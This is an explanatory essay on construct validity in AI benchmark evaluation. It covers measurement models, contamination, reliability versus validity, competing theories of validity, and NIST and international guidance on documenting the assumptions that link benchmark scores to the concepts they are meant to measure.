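# Validity of Proxy Measurements in AI Evaluation: Documenting and Testing the Assumptions That Link Scores to Concepts

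## What does it mean to measure a concept through a proxy?

A proxy measurement is a measurement of one thing that people use to learn about another. Evaluators of artificial intelligence depend on proxies because they cannot observe the properties they care about most, such as reasoning ability, safety or fairness. Instead, they count a system's correct or harmful answers on a test and use the count as a measure of the property. Psychologists have worked this way for over a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from psychology, education and political science. How well the count measures the property depends on the assumptions that link the two. Evaluators often leave those assumptions unwritten, although the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Playbook to its AI Risk Management Framework, asks organisations to document them.

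GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. Developers came to cite a system's score on it as evidence that the system could reason mathematically. *Soohak* (2026), which introduces a research-level mathematics test, reports that language models solved fewer than 10% of such word problems when the early mathematics benchmarks came out. The leading systems now do so well that their scores no longer differ much, and developers have moved on to harder problems. GSM8K is still a useful example because it is simple and other researchers have examined it closely.

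### From a concept to a score

The *concept* of interest here is mathematical reasoning. The technical literature calls this a *construct*. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) defines a construct as an abstract concept that cannot be measured directly, and contrasts it with a criterion, which can. One example of a criterion is accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook, which is measured by giving the system those questions.

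A *benchmark* is a set of test questions, called *items*, and a rule for scoring the answers. An item in the style of GSM8K might be "A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" The correct answer is 54. The *proxy* is the percentage of items the AI system gets right.

To get from the concept to that percentage, somebody had to choose the tasks, the data and the scoring rule. These choices are the concept's *operationalisation*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes them for GSM8K. The concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short free-form answers to grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the reference answer. A different benchmark for the same concept could ask for proofs, or give credit for a sound method despite an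 arithmetic error, and it might well rank the same systems differently.

The choices also make the score depend on other abilities. As Bean and colleagues point out, GSM8K's creators attributed the difficulty of their problems to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they gave their own model a calculator because arithmetic was a likely confounder. Running the same questions without the calculator measures a slightly different mixture of abilities.

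How well a score supports a conclusion depends on how far the conclusion goes beyond the tasks tested. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Concluding that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a fairly small inference, since the two kinds of problem draw on overlapping techniques. But the contest score is weak evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Similarly, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but ask for more clarity when its scores are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

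Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter in a textbook on AI measurement, describes these steps as two kinds of generalisation. The first is from the items on the test to other items drawn in the same way, which ordinary sampling statistics cover. The second is from the items to the concept, and a larger sample does not help to justify it.

### Writing the link down

A *measurement model* is a set of assumptions, usually expressed as an equation, about how the observed quantity depends on the concept and on other factors. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), which argues for bringing measurement models from the social sciences into computer science, uses socioeconomic status as an example. A researcher who uses income as a proxy for status is assuming that status equals income, even if they never write the equation down. This model fails for an artist who has a fortune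 but earns very little.

Anyone who treats a GSM8K score as a system's mathematical reasoning ability has adopted a measurement model in which the score equals the ability. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that taking a score on any benchmark as evidence of a capability already assumes a theory of what the capability is and how it shows up in a test.

About the simplest model that leaves room for things to go wrong is this one:

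X = λη + m + e

X is the score, the only quantity in the equation that an evaluator observes.

η (the Greek letter eta) is the concept, here the system's mathematical reasoning ability. Statisticians call it a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that they estimate from observed ones.

λ (lambda) is the strength of the link: how many points the score rises when the concept rises by one unit and nothing else changes. Reasoning ability has no natural unit, so an evaluator may pick one that makes λ equal to 1. No choice of unit will rescue a λ of zero, which would mean that the score does not respond to the concept at all. (Something close to this has happened at the top of GSM8K. A system that already answers nearly every item correctly has no room to show that it has improved. A straight-line equation cannot express that, which is one reason why evaluators often use curved ones.)

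m is systematic error, meaning anything other than the concept that pushes a given system's score in the same direction each time. It may be positive or negative. A scoring rule that marks "54.00" wrong because the reference answer is "54" lowers the score of a system with a taste for decimals. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a system's training data, raises the score.

e is random error. It covers the luck of which items the benchmark's creators happened to draw and, for systems that pick their words partly at random, the luck of which answer came out on the day. It is as likely to help as to hurt, and over many items or many runs it averages out to nothing.

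Sources differ in how they divide up the error. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the standard model of factor analysis, x = Lf + e, which handles many benchmarks at once and has a single error term. *10 Things to Know About Measurement in Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political scientists, uses separate terms for systematic and non-systematic error. The Stanford AIMS Lab also has a separate term for causes that affect many items at once. A separate term is useful because an evaluator who puts all the error into e will expect all of it to average out, and systematic error does not.

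A single score cannot determine the four unknowns on the right-hand side of the equation. A score of 80 could reflect high ability and no systematic error, or middling ability and a good deal of systematic error. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need outside information, such as other tests, other versions of the questions, or knowledge of what was in the training data.

### Two equal systems, ten points apart

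Suppose that systems A and B have the same mathematical reasoning ability. Each gets 70% right on word problems that neither has seen before. We choose the unit so that λη equals 70 for both.

The benchmark has 300 questions. A's training data contained none of them, and A's expected score is 210, or 70%. B's training data contained 100 of them, with answers, and B reproduces all 100 correctly. B has to work out the other 200 and gets 70% of them right on average, which is 140. B's expected score is therefore 240, or 80%. In the terms of the model, m is 0 for A and 10 for B, so the whole ten-point gap is systematic error.

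Subtracting one system's equation from the other's shows where such a gap can come from:

X(B) − X(A) = λ[η(B) − η(A)] + [m(B) − m(A)] + [e(B) − e(A)]

The first bracket is zero here, because the abilities are equal. The third is luck. The second is 10.

Suppose the benchmark grows by adding questions of the same kind, so that a third of the new ones also appear in B's training data. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the gap, which is roughly the size of a typical chance fluctuation, assuming chance affects the two systems independently.

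| Questions | Expected score, A | Expected score, B | Expected gap | Typical chance fluctuation in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 1.1 points |
| 30,000 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 0.3 points |

Increasing the number of questions from 300 to 30,000 cut the random error to a tenth but did not change the gap. If anything, the larger benchmark is more misleading. With 300 questions, a cautious reader might still wonder whether B had been lucky, but with 30,000 the difference is about thirty times the typical fluctuation and will be significant on any test. B does better on this benchmark even though it is no better at mathematical reasoning.

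The words "of the same kind" matter because new questions reduce a systematic error when they don't share its cause. If the benchmark's creators had added 2,700 freshly written questions to the original 300, B would have seen only 100 of the 3,000 before, and its advantage would have shrunk to one point.

The numbers in this example are invented, but an experiment has shown the same mechanism. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small language models on copies of a mathematics test. The gains in score disappeared when they reworded the questions or changed the numbers in them.

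Jacobs and Wallach make the same point using height. Averaging many measurements of a person with a good ruler gives a value close to their true height, because the errors cancel out. The errors in heights taken from dating profiles don't cancel out, because the research they cite found that both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would give a very precise estimate of the heights people report on dating sites, but it wouldn't remove this bias.

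If m is the same for every system, it cancels when one system's score is subtracted from another's, so the ranking is unaffected. A benchmark whose scoring rule lowers every system's score by five points still ranks the systems correctly, but it will mislead anyone who needs to know whether a system meets a fixed threshold.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement specialists distinguish a score's reliability from its validity. *Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it under the same conditions. *Validity*, or *construct validity*, is how well evidence and argument support reading the score as a measure of the intended concept, though theorists disagree about what validity consists of. Jacobs and Wallach say that reliability is roughly like precision in statistics, and validity is roughly like freedom from bias. They add that validity is always a matter of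 degree.

Classical test theory splits a score into two parts, X = T + E. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* defines T, the "true score", as the score's expected value, in effect its average over endless repetitions, and reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in T. The name "true score" is misleading because averaging removes only e from the earlier equation and leaves λη + m, which includes systematic error. System B's "true score" in the example is 80, and a reliability coefficient counts the ten points that come from B's training data as signal.

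Lengthening a test with comparable items makes it more reliable by a predictable amount. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's example, a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 (where 1 means no random error) reaches 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200. This improvement does not change λ or m, and the lab warns that a benchmark with a reliability of 0.95 might be reliably measuring contamination.

The lab describes a coding benchmark that has stable scores, rankings that barely change between runs, and no problems on any internal check. But its creators took the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top systems are exactly those whose training data included the site. The benchmark is labelled as a test of coding ability, but it measures memorised solutions, and does so precisely. *Working with Data* (Poldrack, 2020) gives a more extreme example, a personality test on which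 the tester records the same number whatever the person answers, so the result is perfectly repeatable even though λ is zero.

Textbooks appear to disagree on whether a measurement can be valid without being reliable. Poldrack pictures measurements as shots at a target and labels one pattern, scattered widely around the centre, "unreliable but valid". The Stanford AIMS Lab holds that reliability is necessary for validity. The disagreement is mostly about whether validity refers to the average of many measurements or to a single measurement. Widely scattered measurements can be right on average, which is of some use to a researcher who can repeat the test a thousand times but of little use to someone who must act on a single benchmark run.

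### Who acts on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to decide what to work on and what to train on next. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if a benchmark does not capture the ability a developer wants, further training may amount to teaching to the test. In the example above, a developer comparing A with B might attribute the ten-point difference to an improvement in B's design and build the next system around it.

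Buyers seldom have any use for the test itself. Kearns observes that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it performs on a particular mathematics benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children. A firm that paid extra for B would gain nothing unless its own work consisted of the 100 questions in B's training data.

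A score can also have legal consequences when regulators use it. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which assessors are to judge with technical tools that include benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues note that developers of such models take on significantly more obligations. The Act does not set a pass mark on a mathematics test, but if a regulator set a threshold of 75 on this one, B would fall under the stricter rules and A would not, though the two are equally capable. An error common to all systems would also matter under a fixed threshold, although it would not change a ranking. If a fault took ten points off every score, both models would avoid the stricter rules.

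## What must be true for a score to reflect the concept?

The equation X = λη + m + e includes η, the system's mathematical reasoning ability, but does not define it. Before estimating η, evaluators have to decide what "mathematical reasoning" covers, and those who decide differently will build different tests. Political scientists have long had the same problem with terms like "democracy". In 2001, two of them, Robert Adcock and David Collier, described a chain of four levels that leads from such a term to a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the chain to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code.

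### From a word to a number

The *background concept*, at the top of the chain, is everything people might mean by the word. The *systematised concept* is the particular definition an evaluator chooses and writes down. The *instrument* is whatever turns that definition into numbers, including the questions, the annotator guidelines, the scoring rules and the formula for the total. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

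Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". An evaluator might narrow the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. "Demeaning" is still too vague to count, so the evaluator uses research in social psychology and sociolinguistics to identify specific language patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is an *indicator*, and the sum of the indicators is, in theory, the amount of demeaning text.

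To build the instrument, the evaluator has to choose annotators. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers are cheapest but may need more training. The evaluator also needs to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilot studies to find where annotators disagree. To produce measurements, the evaluator has to sample the system's outputs and decide which population of outputs the sample should represent.

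Mistakes can enter at any level. Leaving slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", out of the list of patterns is an error in the definition, while a bug that leaves one indicator out of the sum is an error in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues want to keep arguments about the definition separate from arguments about the instrument, partly because different people can contribute to each. For example, a disabled person can point out a gap in the definition without reading any code.

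In their view, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, came with only a general definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped make them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The concept also varies between mathematics benchmarks. MATH's creators describe theirs in terms of problem-solving, while FrontierMath's creators refer to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research.

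The chain does not show which definition is right, but the purpose of the measurement can help. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who may want to know how accurately a model calculates in one application, and a cognitive scientist who may want to know how its mathematics compares with human thinking. Some choices are still partly arbitrary. Anyone who measures how often a system repeats its training data must decide how long a repeated passage has to be, and Wallach and colleagues ask whether 30 tokens (words or parts of words) are enough, or 50. If evaluators report the number they chose, other people can at least object to it.

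### Seven assumptions

Each step along the chain depends on assumptions, as does the further step from measurements to a decision. Here are seven of them, each with an example of how it can fail.

| Step | Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to definition | People who use the score agree on the definition | One lab counts true generalisations as stereotypes and another does not, so the same model gets two different scores |
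| Definition to instrument | The items cover the whole concept | A test of mathematical reasoning contains no proofs |
| Definition to instrument | The items make no irrelevant demands | A system that can do the algebra misreads a blurred photograph of the question |
| Definition to instrument | The total combines the items sensibly | In a safety average, refusing to write insults makes up for giving instructions for a bomb |
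| Instrument to measurements | The scoring is correct | An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, favours long answers |
| Instrument to measurements | The test works equally well for every system | The prompt follows one developer's house format, which other developers' systems handle badly |
| Measurements to use | Performance carries over from the test to the job | A coding assistant passes short exercises but breaks a firm's twenty-year-old payroll program |

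Several of these failures correspond to terms in the equation. The blurred photograph and the judge's bias toward long answers both add systematic error, m. If the test works better for some systems than others, then m or λ differs between systems, and subtracting one score from another no longer removes the distortion.

An evaluator can test most of the assumptions by experiment, for example by typing out the photographed question, grading a sample of answers by hand or rewriting the prompt. The exception is the agreed definition, because whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype is a decision about how to use the word.

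A change that helps satisfy one assumption can also make another less likely to hold. Adding proofs to a mathematics test improves its coverage, but a correct proof can be worded in many ways, so it can't be scored by matching it against a reference answer. A person or an LLM judge has to grade it, which makes the scoring less dependable.

### Does the concept cause the answers, or consist of them?

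Wallach and colleagues ask that a definition include how the concept relates to what people can observe. This relationship can take two main forms, which call for different statistics.

In a *reflective* model, the concept causes the answers. Mathematical ability is usually treated like this: a system gets questions right because it is good at mathematics. For item number i, the model is

xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ

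Since the same η appears in every item's equation, a system with more of it tends to do better on all the items, so the items should correlate. If η and the item scores are scaled to have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the correlation between two items is λᵢ × λⱼ. Items with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. A correlation near zero would be evidence against the model.

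In a *formative* model, the items make up the concept:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

C is the concept and the w's are weights. This equation does not require the items to correlate. The count of demeaning text works this way, because a text can compare a group to animals without comparing it to a disease.

The Apgar score for newborns is a common example from medicine. Shortly after birth, a doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, then adds up the points. One baby can score 8 because its skin is blue, and another because it has a slow heartbeat and weak muscle tone. Even if heart rate and skin colour were only weakly correlated, doctors would keep both in the score because both matter.

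The Apgar score also has a reflective interpretation. A shortage of oxygen can slow the heart, weaken the muscles and turn the skin blue, so if the score is meant to measure that shortage, these signs should tend to occur together. The appropriate model depends on what the score is meant to represent, and correlations among the signs do not determine that on their own.

The same choice arises with a composite safety index for AI systems. Suppose that the index has three parts: how often a system refuses dangerous requests, how often it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and how often it keeps private data private. Suppose too that, across a group of systems, the average correlation between the parts is only 0.1. A common measure of internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, is then

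α = kr̄ / [1 + (k − 1)r̄] = (3 × 0.1) / (1 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.25

where k is the number of parts and r̄ is their average correlation. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 0.7. An evaluator who believes that a single trait of "safety" lies behind all three parts should be worried by 0.25. An evaluator who defines safety as the combination of the three has no reason to expect a high alpha in the first place.

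Using the wrong test can damage the index. The usual way to raise alpha is to remove the part that correlates least with the others. If that part is privacy, the shortened index no longer distinguishes a system that leaks medical records from one that keeps them confidential.

For a formative index, the evaluator has to justify the weights instead. A system that scores 90, 90 and 30 on the three parts has the same average as one that scores 70 on each. Whether they are equally safe depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and an evaluator who thinks it cannot might report the lowest of the three scores.

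*Extending basic principles of measurement models*, which is about questionnaires for medical patients, matches each model with suitable statistics. For reflective models, it lists factor analysis, which explains correlations between items by a few underlying variables, and item response theory, which relates the probability of each answer to the respondent's level on the concept. For models in which the items cause the concept, it lists methods such as regression against a separate estimate of the concept. For example, an evaluator could check the safety index against records of harmful incidents. It also describes a continuum from one model to the other, so some tests will fall in between.

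Psychologists have long known that correlations between test items are not, by themselves, good evidence of validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that high correlations support a test's validity only if the theory of the trait calls for them.

### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl proposed comparing a test's scores with everything theory predicts about the concept. They called the set of predicted relations a *nomological network*, meaning a network of laws. Some laws link the concept to observable things, some link it to other concepts, and some link observable things to each other.

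Their example is a test that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That fits the theory, but perhaps the test measures academic ambition instead, and ambitious students sweat more over exams. However, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with the students' career aims, and ambition could not explain all of these results.

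Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough limits on how much of a test's variation comes from the concept. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, squaring gives a lower limit of 36%, so creativity would account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the task might share something other than creativity.

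A network for mathematical reasoning in AI would also specify which relations should be absent. For example, how often a number appears in a system's training data should not affect whether the system can reason with it. Wallach and colleagues cite research from 2022 that found the two were correlated in some cases, which is evidence against interpreting the scores as a measure of reasoning alone.

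The drawback of this approach is that it needs a theory detailed enough to make predictions. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation still lacks explicit networks, which they consider vital. Psychology may not be a good model either. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity in this way, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

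Samuel Messick treated the different kinds of evidence about a test, including the consequences of using it, as parts of a single judgement of construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach explain that measurements affect how people understand the concept being measured, so the assessment should include the values behind a test and the effects of using it. A possible example from AI is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for toxic language that uses an automatic classifier to score a model's outputs. Branford and Kraft argue that AI researchers have come to accept the classifier's output as the standard for toxicity, despite its biases.

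Messick counted harm against a test's validity mainly when it came from a fault in the measurement, such as missing content or irrelevant difficulty. His position is therefore largely compatible with the objection that a harmful test can still be accurate. For example, a good test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help a terrorist choose a model. That would be a reason to keep the results secret, but the test would still measure that knowledge accurately.

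Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, starts with the intended use of a score. The tester sets out each step of the argument from the answers to the decision, then examines the weakest step most closely. For example, a firm that wants to use a mathematics benchmark to choose a system for checking invoices has to show that the marking is correct, that a score on these 300 questions indicates how the system would do on similar ones, that a system good at such questions is also good at checking invoices, and that a system this good is worth buying. The step from questions to invoices is probably the weakest, because real invoices have missing lines and illegible totals. A researcher who only wants to know which of two training methods gives better results on word problems can leave that step out.

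This makes the work manageable, since a modest claim needs only modest evidence. It also gives a lot of responsibility to whoever writes the argument, and a firm that has already decided to buy may not look hard for the argument's weakest step.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity research should study how the attribute produces the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. Cronbach and Meehl had recommended something similar as one method among many, pointing out that a low score on a mathematics test means something different if students often misread the questions. With an AI system, an evaluator could change one feature of a question at a time and see which changes affect the answer.

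The definition is hard to satisfy. A formative safety index does not meet it, because the index is calculated from its parts and so cannot cause them, though it might still be a useful summary. It is also unclear whether "mathematical reasoning" names one thing inside a language model, several things or nothing in particular. The causal view still has supporters. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new concept of validity that, like Borsboom's, is causal and specific to measurement.

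The four accounts can disagree about the same benchmark. For example, larger models might do better on a mathematics test only because they have memorised more of the questions. If larger models also happen to be better at checking invoices, the scores will predict performance on that task fairly well. Under Kane's approach, a firm may use the test to choose a system for checking invoices for as long as that pattern lasts. For Borsboom and colleagues, it is not a valid test of mathematical reasoning, however well it predicts. Someone following Cronbach and Meehl might wrongly accept the test as valid until an evaluator reworded the questions and the scores fell. Messick would also want to know what happens once developers learn that firms use the scores to decide what to buy. If developers train small models on the questions, the scores will stop predicting performance on invoices.

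### From psychology to computing

To make these ideas usable in computing, Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Face validity is whether the measurements look plausible, and content validity is whether they capture the substance of the concept. Convergent validity is whether they correlate highly with other measures of the same concept. Discriminant validity is whether they correlate with measures of other concepts no more than the relationship between the concepts warrants. Predictive validity is whether the measurements predict related things that were not used to produce them, and hypothesis validity is whether they support what researchers already believe about the concept. Consequential validity, which comes from Messick, concerns the effects of using the measurements.

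Jacobs and Wallach's most telling example comes from American healthcare. Some health programmes offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and have used predictive models to select those who would benefit most. This use of the models relies on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and often also on the assumption that these are the patients whose care will cost the most. But care costs less for people who have trouble getting it than for equally ill people who get it easily. Jacobs and Wallach describe an analysis of one such model by Obermeyer and colleagues. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

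A model like this could predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong patients. Computer scientists usually test a model by checking its predictions against data not used to train it, and here those data would also record costs. The problem shows up only when someone compares the predictions with a separate measure of health.

Agreement between measures can hide an error they share. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Innocent people are sometimes arrested, and many crimes lead to no arrest. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to correlate with scores from other tools that rely on arrests, but that correlation would be false reassurance because the tools have the same weakness.

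Jacobs and Wallach use the distinction between a concept and its operationalisation to interpret a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then showed that a tool like COMPAS cannot be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that better measurement could not have settled the dispute because the two sides were using different concepts of fairness, and people have to decide which one they want.

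### Matching the evidence to the claim

The four-level chain is most useful to someone designing a new test. Salaudeen and colleagues are more concerned with existing benchmarks and with readers who had no part in making them. They quote Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and they ask which claims an existing score can support. The answer differs from one claim to the next, as in their Olympiad example.

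Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and non-experts do much worse on them, even with access to Google.

The most modest claim is that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these subjects. GPQA tests this directly, so the main checks are whether the questions cover the subjects well and whether the result holds in other settings. Experts wrote the questions and score higher on them than non-experts, which both support the claim, but the question writers may have left out topics outside their own specialisms.

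A somewhat broader claim is that the system can answer scientific questions in general, including ones that aren't multiple choice. To support this claim, the evaluator also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict success on other scientific questions, such as those in real graduate exams. Salaudeen and colleagues looked only at the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA and found no test of this.

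The broadest claim is that the system has a general ability to reason. Reasoning is a construct, so the evaluator needs evidence that the questions cover its parts, that the scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and that the scores do not just measure knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues judged the first point unclear and the second untested. They judged the third uncertain because a system might do well on GPQA largely by remembering a lot of science.

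They would also ask for stronger evidence when mistakes are more harmful, so a claim about reasoning that supports medical triage needs more evidence than one about puzzle games. They acknowledge that their ratings of each claim are subjective. Two careful readers could disagree about how much evidence is enough, but they would be judging the same claim.

### Can any benchmark measure general ability?

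Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that some claims are too general for any benchmark to establish. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues think a benchmark of general "visual understanding" or "language understanding" is similarly impossible, because any set of test items is finite, comes from a particular place and time, and reflects somebody's choices.

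ImageNet, an influential benchmark, is a large collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Yet 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE is an equally relevant example, an influential benchmark of general language understanding. Its creators started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of their colleagues, eliminated some for practical reasons such as licensing problems, and ended up with about nine tasks, all of which required classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. Success on those tasks shows that a system can handle a variety of such problems, but much of language use lies outside them.

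Raji and colleagues argue that making the benchmarks bigger would not help them measure broader abilities. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities by other methods, such as audits, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and close analysis of its errors. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that a correct answer does not show how a system arrived at it, since general intelligence is only one of many ways to get a question right.

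A finite set of tasks can support a broader conclusion. Pollsters draw conclusions about millions of voters from a thousand interviews, and every exam covers only part of its subject. Cronbach and Meehl defended conclusions about unobserved abilities on similar grounds. If scores on many different tasks rise and fall together and also predict performance on new tasks, it is reasonable to infer something more general than the tasks themselves.

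Two other works suggest what a good test of generality would need. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) proposes that a system can be general if it solves almost all problems of a given kind up to some level of difficulty. A pocket calculator is general at multiplication even though it fails on very large numbers, but a calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) calls for the creators of an intelligence benchmark to show statistically that success on it correlates with success on a range of real-world tasks. It should also be impossible to achieve a high score simply by using unlimited training data, which would rule out many of the shortcuts to a correct answer.

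This reply shows that a finite benchmark can sometimes measure a general ability, but it gives little reason to think that ImageNet or GLUE does. A poll works because the pollster knows who the voters are and can sample them. The calculator example works because everyone knows what counts as a multiplication problem, and the number of digits roughly indicates its difficulty. For "language understanding", someone would first have to define which problems count and how to sample them fairly, and surveying colleagues doesn't settle either question.

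## How should evaluators document their assumptions?

Most people who use a benchmark score did not help build the benchmark, so they can check the assumptions behind it only if someone has written them down in enough detail that a critic could show them to be wrong. For example, "The questions cover graduate-level biology" is too vague, but a biologist could check in an afternoon whether "at least eight of the ten main topics on a standard graduate syllabus appear in the questions."

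### What NIST asks for

NIST, the US standards agency, wrote a Playbook of suggested actions to accompany its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The Playbook section *Measure* deals with proxies under item Measure 2.5, which covers whether a system is valid and reliable. There, NIST warns that development teams often build proxies for things they cannot observe directly, such as fairness, hireability, honesty and the propensity to commit a crime.

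NIST suggests that organisations document the assumptions behind their measurement models, to "ensure proxies accurately reflect the concept being measured". It also suggests using standard statistical methods to test "bias, inferential associations, correlation, and covariance" in those models. NIST probably took the idea of measurement models from Jacobs and Wallach's paper, which it lists among its references for Measure 2.5.

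The advice applies to both kinds of measurement in the examples. A hiring system is the instrument that measures hireability, a property of a person, but someone else has to measure fairness because it is a property of the system.

NIST does not explain how the four statistical tests differ, but a hiring tool that scores job applicants can illustrate them. A test of bias would compare the scores of equally capable applicants from different groups. "Inferential associations" is not a standard term. It presumably means relationships that hold beyond the people in the sample, for example that high-scoring applicants do better in the job by more than chance would explain. Correlation is how closely the scores track another measure, such as managers' ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Covariance expresses the same relationship in the original units:

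covariance = correlation × standard deviation of the scores × standard deviation of the ratings

If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between them is 0.4, their covariance is 2. Doubling every rating would double the covariance but not change the correlation.

Measure 2.5 does not specify a test, sample size, pass mark or format for the record. An organisation that finds a correlation of 0.4 between its scores and later job performance has to decide for itself whether that is good enough. Writing an assumption down also does not ensure that it is true. NIST seems to regard the problem as unsolved, because its list of open questions about AI measurement includes how evaluators can develop construct validity.

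Other parts of the Playbook fill some of the gaps. NIST suggests recording why an organisation chose its metrics, which ones it considered but did not use, which risks it will not measure, and how test conditions differ from actual use. The list of unused metrics is valuable because it can reveal selective reporting. If a company tries five equally good benchmarks, each with a typical chance error of 3 points, and reports only its best result, that result will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A reader who doesn't know about the other four benchmarks can't tell that this has happened.

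All of this is voluntary. NIST calls the Playbook "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those topics don't concern measurement models, so the advice on proxies may well survive the revision.

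### Newer guidance

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides benchmark evaluation into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have followed.

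The draft is more specific about reporting than the Playbook is. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, it advises evaluators to qualify their claims, consider publishing item-level results as well as averages, and release transcripts of what the systems did. The researchers also wanted evaluators to run every task several times. An agent that fails the same 30% of tasks on every run has the same accuracy as one that fails a different 30% each time, but a firm can plan around only the first agent's failures.

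*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the most detailed advice on choosing a proxy. It is the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. (The group's earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.) The UK's AI Security Institute announced the document's completion in July 2026. It builds on AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who use tests that other people have made.

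The Network wants these evaluators to define the concept precisely before testing, and to state what the definition leaves out. For each benchmark they consider, they should write down what its creators claim it measures and how accurate the claim is. They should also record whether the benchmark measures the concept directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about.

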